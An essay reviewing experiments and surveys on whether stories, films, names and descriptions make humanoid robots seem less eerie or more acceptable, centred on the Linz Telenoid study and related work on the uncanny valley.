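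Reactions to a robot can vary widely even when its designers try to make it creepy. Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues (2026), in *It Almost Wanted to Hurt Someone*, built a robot called Spike from features that earlier research had linked to unease. It was dark blue and about 93 centimetres tall, with spikes on its head, a distorted face, twitching eyes and jerky movements. The average disturbance rating from 104 people was 3.40, below the midpoint of 4, but individual ratings ran from 1 to 7. Of the 435 words people chose to describe Spike, "angry" appeared 28 times, "cool" 16 times and "creepy" only 6 times. Most of the participants were teenagers, who may find a robot with a mohawk appealing. Still, the same features amused some people and disturbed others, so reactions depend a good deal on how viewers interpret the robot, and a story could influence that interpretation.

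### What people expect before they meet a robot

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, proposed a mathematical version of the idea that eeriness comes from broken expectations. In their model, people expect a typical robot to have a certain human-likeness μ, give or take some uncertainty, and they like a robot less the more it surprises them. If a robot's human-likeness is y, their affinity for it as a robot is

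A(y) = −½ ln(2πV) − (y − μ)² / 2V

where V combines the vagueness of the expectation with the vagueness of what they see. The model does the same calculation for the category "human" and averages the two results, weighted by how likely the thing is to belong to each category. A valley appears in the middle because a half-human face fits neither category well.

In this model, a text read beforehand could help even if it didn't make the robot seem more human, because it could move μ closer to Telenoid and so make (y − μ)² smaller. But the leaflet also described Telenoid's appearance, so it should have worked about as well as the story. Surprise at the robot's looks therefore can't be the whole explanation.

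Honda and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which people saw a sharp or blurred picture of a robot before judging blends of robot and human faces. The sharp picture made robot-like faces feel more familiar. The model also predicted that a vaguer expectation would help with the in-between faces, but the blurred picture did not. Blurring the faces they judged did reduce the dip. A clear idea of what robots look like thus seems to help mainly with robots that match it.

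Expectations can also work against a robot once it starts to talk. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. Telenoid had an advantage because a museum employee did the talking, so visitors whom the story had led to expect something human got a human conversation. The same story might reduce eeriness less for a robot that has to converse on its own.

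## Other tests of stories, films and descriptions of robots

Every visitor in Linz met the same robot, so the story may have worked only because Telenoid looks so odd and unfinished. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Straßmann and Mara (2017) examined this question in *A long time ago in a galaxy far, far away*, studying how both narration and a robot's appearance affect what people think of it. Banks (2020) evidently cites this work in *Optimus Primed*, a survey about robot characters in the media, for the point that a narrative can help whatever the robot's shape.

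If that is right, the Linz result is not specific to Telenoid. But it is hard to establish that a story helps all robots equally, because an experiment needs far more people to show that a story helps one robot more than another than to show that it helps at all. When Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) planned a test of this general kind in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, they multiplied the sample needed for a simple comparison by eight. Mara worked on both the Linz experiment and the follow-up, so the follow-up does not come from an independent team.

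### A film about a household robot

In their 2016 study, Appel and colleagues replaced the one-page story with a whole film. They randomly assigned 65 students to one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. In the control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists set out to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films of about an hour and a half, and they had the same rating on the film site IMDb. After excluding three students who missed the follow-up survey and six who had seen or heard of one of the films, the researchers had 56 participants, with an average age of 21.

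None of the students met a robot or rated one for eeriness, so the experiment tests the theory behind the Linz result, that stories help people make sense of unfamiliar machines, more than the result itself.

The students answered questions on five-point scales straight after the film and again online about 16 days later. The questions covered how clear an idea they had of humanlike robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their principles and self-image, and how willing they would be to use one. The table shows the main estimates.

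| Estimate | After the film | 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the robot film on clarity | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Link between clarity and personal fit | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Link between personal fit and willingness | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Indirect effect along this chain (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.07 to 0.70) | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.76) |
| Overall effect of the robot film on willingness | 0.16 (p = .54) | 0.12 (p = .65) |

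The robot film raised clarity by a full point, and the effect had barely faded two weeks later. But students who saw it were not reliably more willing to use such a robot than students who saw the control film.

The indirect effect is the product of the first three rows (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30). It can exist without an overall effect because a film can influence people in several ways that cancel out. In this kind of model, the overall effect is the sum of every route from the film to willingness. The route through clarity and then personal fit contributed 0.30 and the film's direct effect was 0.03, but the total was 0.16, so the remaining routes must have contributed about −0.17. Appel and colleagues suggested that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off. For example, a student who learns exactly what a care robot does might decide never to own one.

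The overall effect is also very uncertain. Its standard error of 0.25 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.66, so the film could have made students somewhat less willing or much more willing. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect. The students watched in groups of 5 to 18, so people in the same room may have influenced one another.

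The indirect effect shows that the answers fit a chain in which the film makes the idea clearer, clarity makes it feel like a better personal fit, and that fit makes people more willing to use a robot. It can't show that the film made anyone more willing because, as in the museum experiment, the researchers controlled only the first step. The other two steps are correlations, and some of the questions behind them overlap, so anyone who likes the idea will score high on both personal fit and willingness. For personal fit, the researchers asked students whether they were reluctant to imagine service robots supporting elderly people, and for willingness, whether they could imagine using such a robot in their own old age.

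The effect on clarity is more solid but not very surprising, because one item asked whether students could name chores that a robot might do for elderly people, and half of them had just watched a film about a robot that looks after an old man. A documentary might have worked as well, and Appel and colleagues recommend testing one. The students found the two films equally absorbing, and the results did not depend on how absorbed they were. This is weak evidence against the idea that stories work by absorbing people, although a sample of 56 students is too small to settle the question.

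The Linz story, about an alien robot travelling through time, made people more willing to adopt Telenoid. The film *Robot and Frank* had no clear overall effect, even though it is the kind of plausible near-future story that Appel and colleagues expected to work best. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the museum visitors had just held the robot and the students were thinking about care robots in general. Still, they give no sign that a plausible story works better.

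One reason may be that the robot's origin was the only fantastic part of the Linz story. In the passage EEJournal quotes, Telenoid's task is to "help people from planet Earth to maintain their human relationships", which is roughly what its makers built it to do. Readers could disregard the distant planet and still learn what the robot does.

### Harming, naming and describing robots

Grundke and colleagues tried to make people like a robot by making them feel sorry for it. In their first experiment, which had 559 American participants, some read that a robot could think and feel, and others read that it was a simple tool. They then watched a 50-second video of Atlas, a faceless two-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In one version, Atlas put boxes on a shelf and walked around. In the other, a man with a hockey stick kept pushing a box out of its reach and then knocked the robot over.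 The second experiment, with 396 people, used longer videos in which a narrator described the robot's abilities.

In both experiments, people felt more empathy for the mistreated robot, and those who felt more empathy liked it more. This indirect effect raised liking by 0.40 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the second. Overall, people liked the mistreated robot slightly more than the other robot in the first experiment (3.84 against 3.70) and slightly less in the second (3.42 against 3.56), though the second difference could be due to chance.

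In both experiments, subtracting the indirect effect from the overall difference leaves about −0.26. Apart from the effect of pity, seeing the robot harmed seems to have lowered its rating by about a quarter of a point, and pity offset this only in the first experiment. Grundke and colleagues suspect that a robot looks incompetent when a man with a stick can stop it working. The film experiment also found a positive indirect effect alongside an opposing one, but these samples were large enough to make the opposing effect credible.

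In earlier text-only experiments by Appel and his co-workers, people found robots with minds eerier. Unexpectedly, when people saw Atlas on screen, describing it as having a mind made no reliable difference to how much they liked it in the first experiment, and in the second they preferred the robot with a mind (3.61 against 3.38). Grundke and colleagues point out that Atlas looks very mechanical, whereas readers of the earlier descriptions had to imagine the robot.

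*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) also found a preference for robots with minds. People who had watched videos suggesting that robots could be conscious expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by them, even though they saw such robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive. The same information about a robot can evidently attract or repel people, perhaps depending on what they see along with it. A text that helped with Telenoid therefore may not help with a robot that looks quite different.

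A name, though much shorter than a story, may also make a robot less eerie. In *Just Name it*, El Halabi and Trendel (2024) ran four experiments, one with live interactions, using four humanoid service robots in different settings. Customers who named the robot were more willing to buy from the business again than customers whose robot had no name or a name chosen by the store. El Halabi and Trendel explain that naming the robot made it feel more familiar and gave customers a sense of control, which made the robot less eerie.

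A name from the store gives the robot an identity, much as the story in the Linz experiment gave Telenoid a species and a home, but the store's name worked less well than letting people choose one. The museum visitors in Linz had no say in the story, so a sense of control is unlikely to explain why the story helped. Familiarity could still be part of the explanation.

Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot* summarises a 2024 online experiment in which Katharina Kühne and her co-authors prompted people to think of robots in a social context. This made people like and trust the robots more overall, but the more humanlike robots still seemed more uncanny than the others. The Linz story may similarly have improved people's view of Telenoid by improving their view of robots in general. Testing this would require several robots, some eerie and some not.

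*How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025) reports that videos and short texts about such robots made people's attitudes less negative (d = 0.41) and left them feeling closer to the robots (d = 0.84). Effects of this kind are easy to get on a questionnaire, because people who have just seen friendly material about robots can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

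Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, used a measure that is harder to adjust in this way. They asked people to strike a simple robotic object and tested whether a story about the object affected how much they hesitated. A similar test with Telenoid could measure how readily people pick it up.

### What surveys of robot films add

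An experiment with one film provides little evidence about people who have watched robots on screen all their lives. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and how negatively they felt about robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (r = −.28), but the number of films accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

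Riek and colleagues recognise that the direction of cause is unclear, because people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. This is a serious worry with their sample, because they recruited 132 of the participants at a London event where people in costume explored film sets before a screening of *Blade Runner*.

Riek and colleagues also linked three films with friendly robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, to more positive attitudes. They describe these tests as Bonferroni corrected, but the published F values correspond to uncorrected p-values of about .03, .04 and .05. Correcting for the twelve films would multiply each p-value by twelve, putting all three above .3. The survey is therefore weak evidence that any particular film improved attitudes.

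Banks asked 410 US residents, chosen to resemble the national population, to name as many robot characters as they could remember and to rate how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it. The participants then watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray and judged it. The number of characters they remembered had no detectable relation to their judgements of Ray. Banks was partly repeating an earlier survey by Sundar and colleagues, in which older adults who remembered more film robots were less anxious about robots.

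The results of the two surveys may be compatible. The degrees of freedom that Banks reports imply that the test of remembered characters covered only 49 people. A test that small would fail about half the time to detect a correlation as strong as the one in Riek's survey.

Sympathy did matter somewhat in Banks's survey, in an analysis of nearly the whole sample. People who felt more sympathy for the characters they remembered, and thought them better, were more inclined to trust Ray, to credit it with feelings and to accept an invitation to work with it. The ratings of the characters and of Ray shared about 7% of their variation. Banks suggests that people carry their feelings about fictional robots over to real ones, but some people may simply sympathise easily with robots, fictional or real.

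### Whether meeting the robot is enough

There would be little point in using a story to make robots less eerie if people soon got used to them anyway. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Jakub Złotowski and colleagues tested whether people do. They had 58 Japanese students hold three conversations with a robot, two of them mock job interviews. In half of the conditions, the robot was Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man, which the researchers gave a childlike voice and jerky movements to make sure it was uncanny. In the other half, it was Robovie R2, which is plainly a machine.

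The small fall in eeriness between the first and third conversations was about the same for both robots, so the android stayed eerier (3.31 out of 5 on average, against 3.01). A reaction-time test of how quickly the students associated the robot with words such as "freaky" showed no change. The students may have become more generous in their answers while their automatic reaction stayed the same, or the test may have missed a small change. Every student met a robot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contact from that of answering the same questions several times.

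Złotowski and co-workers found almost no correlation between how human a robot seemed and how eerie it was (r = .07), but visitors in Linz who saw Telenoid as more human tended to find it less eerie. The link Mara and Appel used to explain their result may therefore not be general.

Getting used to one robot may not make others less eerie. In *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley* (2018), people met a humanoid in person before they looked at pictures of robots. They still found the highly humanlike ones eerie and avoided looking at them. A story about one robot might likewise change only how people react to that robot.

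On the other hand, many people who meet an android do not seem to need help. Złotowski and co-workers describe an earlier interview study at an Ars Electronica festival, in which most visitors who had interacted with an android did not mention an uncanny feeling. But festival visitors who choose to talk to an android are probably less easily unsettled than most people, and some may have had the feeling without thinking to mention it.

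### Threatening stories

The stories and films in these experiments show robots as helpful, likeable or pitiable, while much science fiction does the opposite. Appel and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for stories in which a new technology is the dangerous product of human arrogance. They expected any neutral or positive portrayal to help.

Mara and Appel's theory seems to apply to frightening stories too. A story about a killer robot also gives the robot meaning, because it supplies a purpose, a history and a clear relation to the reader. The theory would therefore predict that such a story makes a robot less eerie but more feared. Researchers could test this by giving some visitors a story in which Telenoid comes from Telvikos to spy on people, and measuring eeriness and fear separately. If the visitors found the robot both scarier and eerier, the friendly tone of the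 original story would seem more important than the way it made sense of the robot.

For now, the evidence on threatening fiction comes from surveys and interviews. In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) surveyed 433 people and found that those who knew of more fictional robots they saw as negative were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. But people who already fear robots may also judge fictional ones more harshly. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, one interviewee said, "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this." The interviewee's uncertainty is reasonable, since people are often unsure where their fears come from.

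Other survey results suggest that robot villains don't necessarily make people hostile to robots. Riek and colleagues found no link between negative attitudes toward robots and having seen any of the films that portrayed them unfavorably, such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Banks's survey, the Terminator and Ultron, the murderous robot in the *Avengers* films, were among the characters that most often received the highest sympathy ratings. Viewers can evidently sympathize with a dangerous robot, so whether a film's robots are friendly or threatening may not predict its effects very well.

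### Expectations that real robots miss

Horstmann and Krämer found that people with more experience of robots in the media expected real robots to have greater skills. People with these higher expectations also believed more strongly that robots would become part of society and of their own lives. Stories that make people look forward to robots may therefore also make them expect too much. Mara and colleagues noted in 2022 that people usually picture a robot as a machine with arms, legs and a head, although such robots hardly exist in everyday life.

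The film experiment could not have detected this problem, because the students never met a real care robot. Some of those who came away with a clear idea of Frank's robot might have been let down by a real one that can't hold a conversation or find its way round a kitchen, because the film had given them a clear but inaccurate idea of care robots. To find out, researchers would have to introduce viewers to a real robot after the film and compare them with people who had seen the control film.

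In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, students lived with a robot kitten. Their expectations came partly from the media, partly from experience of other robots, and partly from the robot's resemblance to a cat. Some expected something extraordinary and were disappointed, while others thought they knew what they were getting and were pleasantly surprised.

The Linz story probably avoided disappointing visitors because, although it involved space travel, it gave Telenoid a job the robot can do. A story that presented Telenoid as a wise or affectionate companion might have reduced eeriness just as well at first, but then disappointed visitors when the robot fell short of that description.
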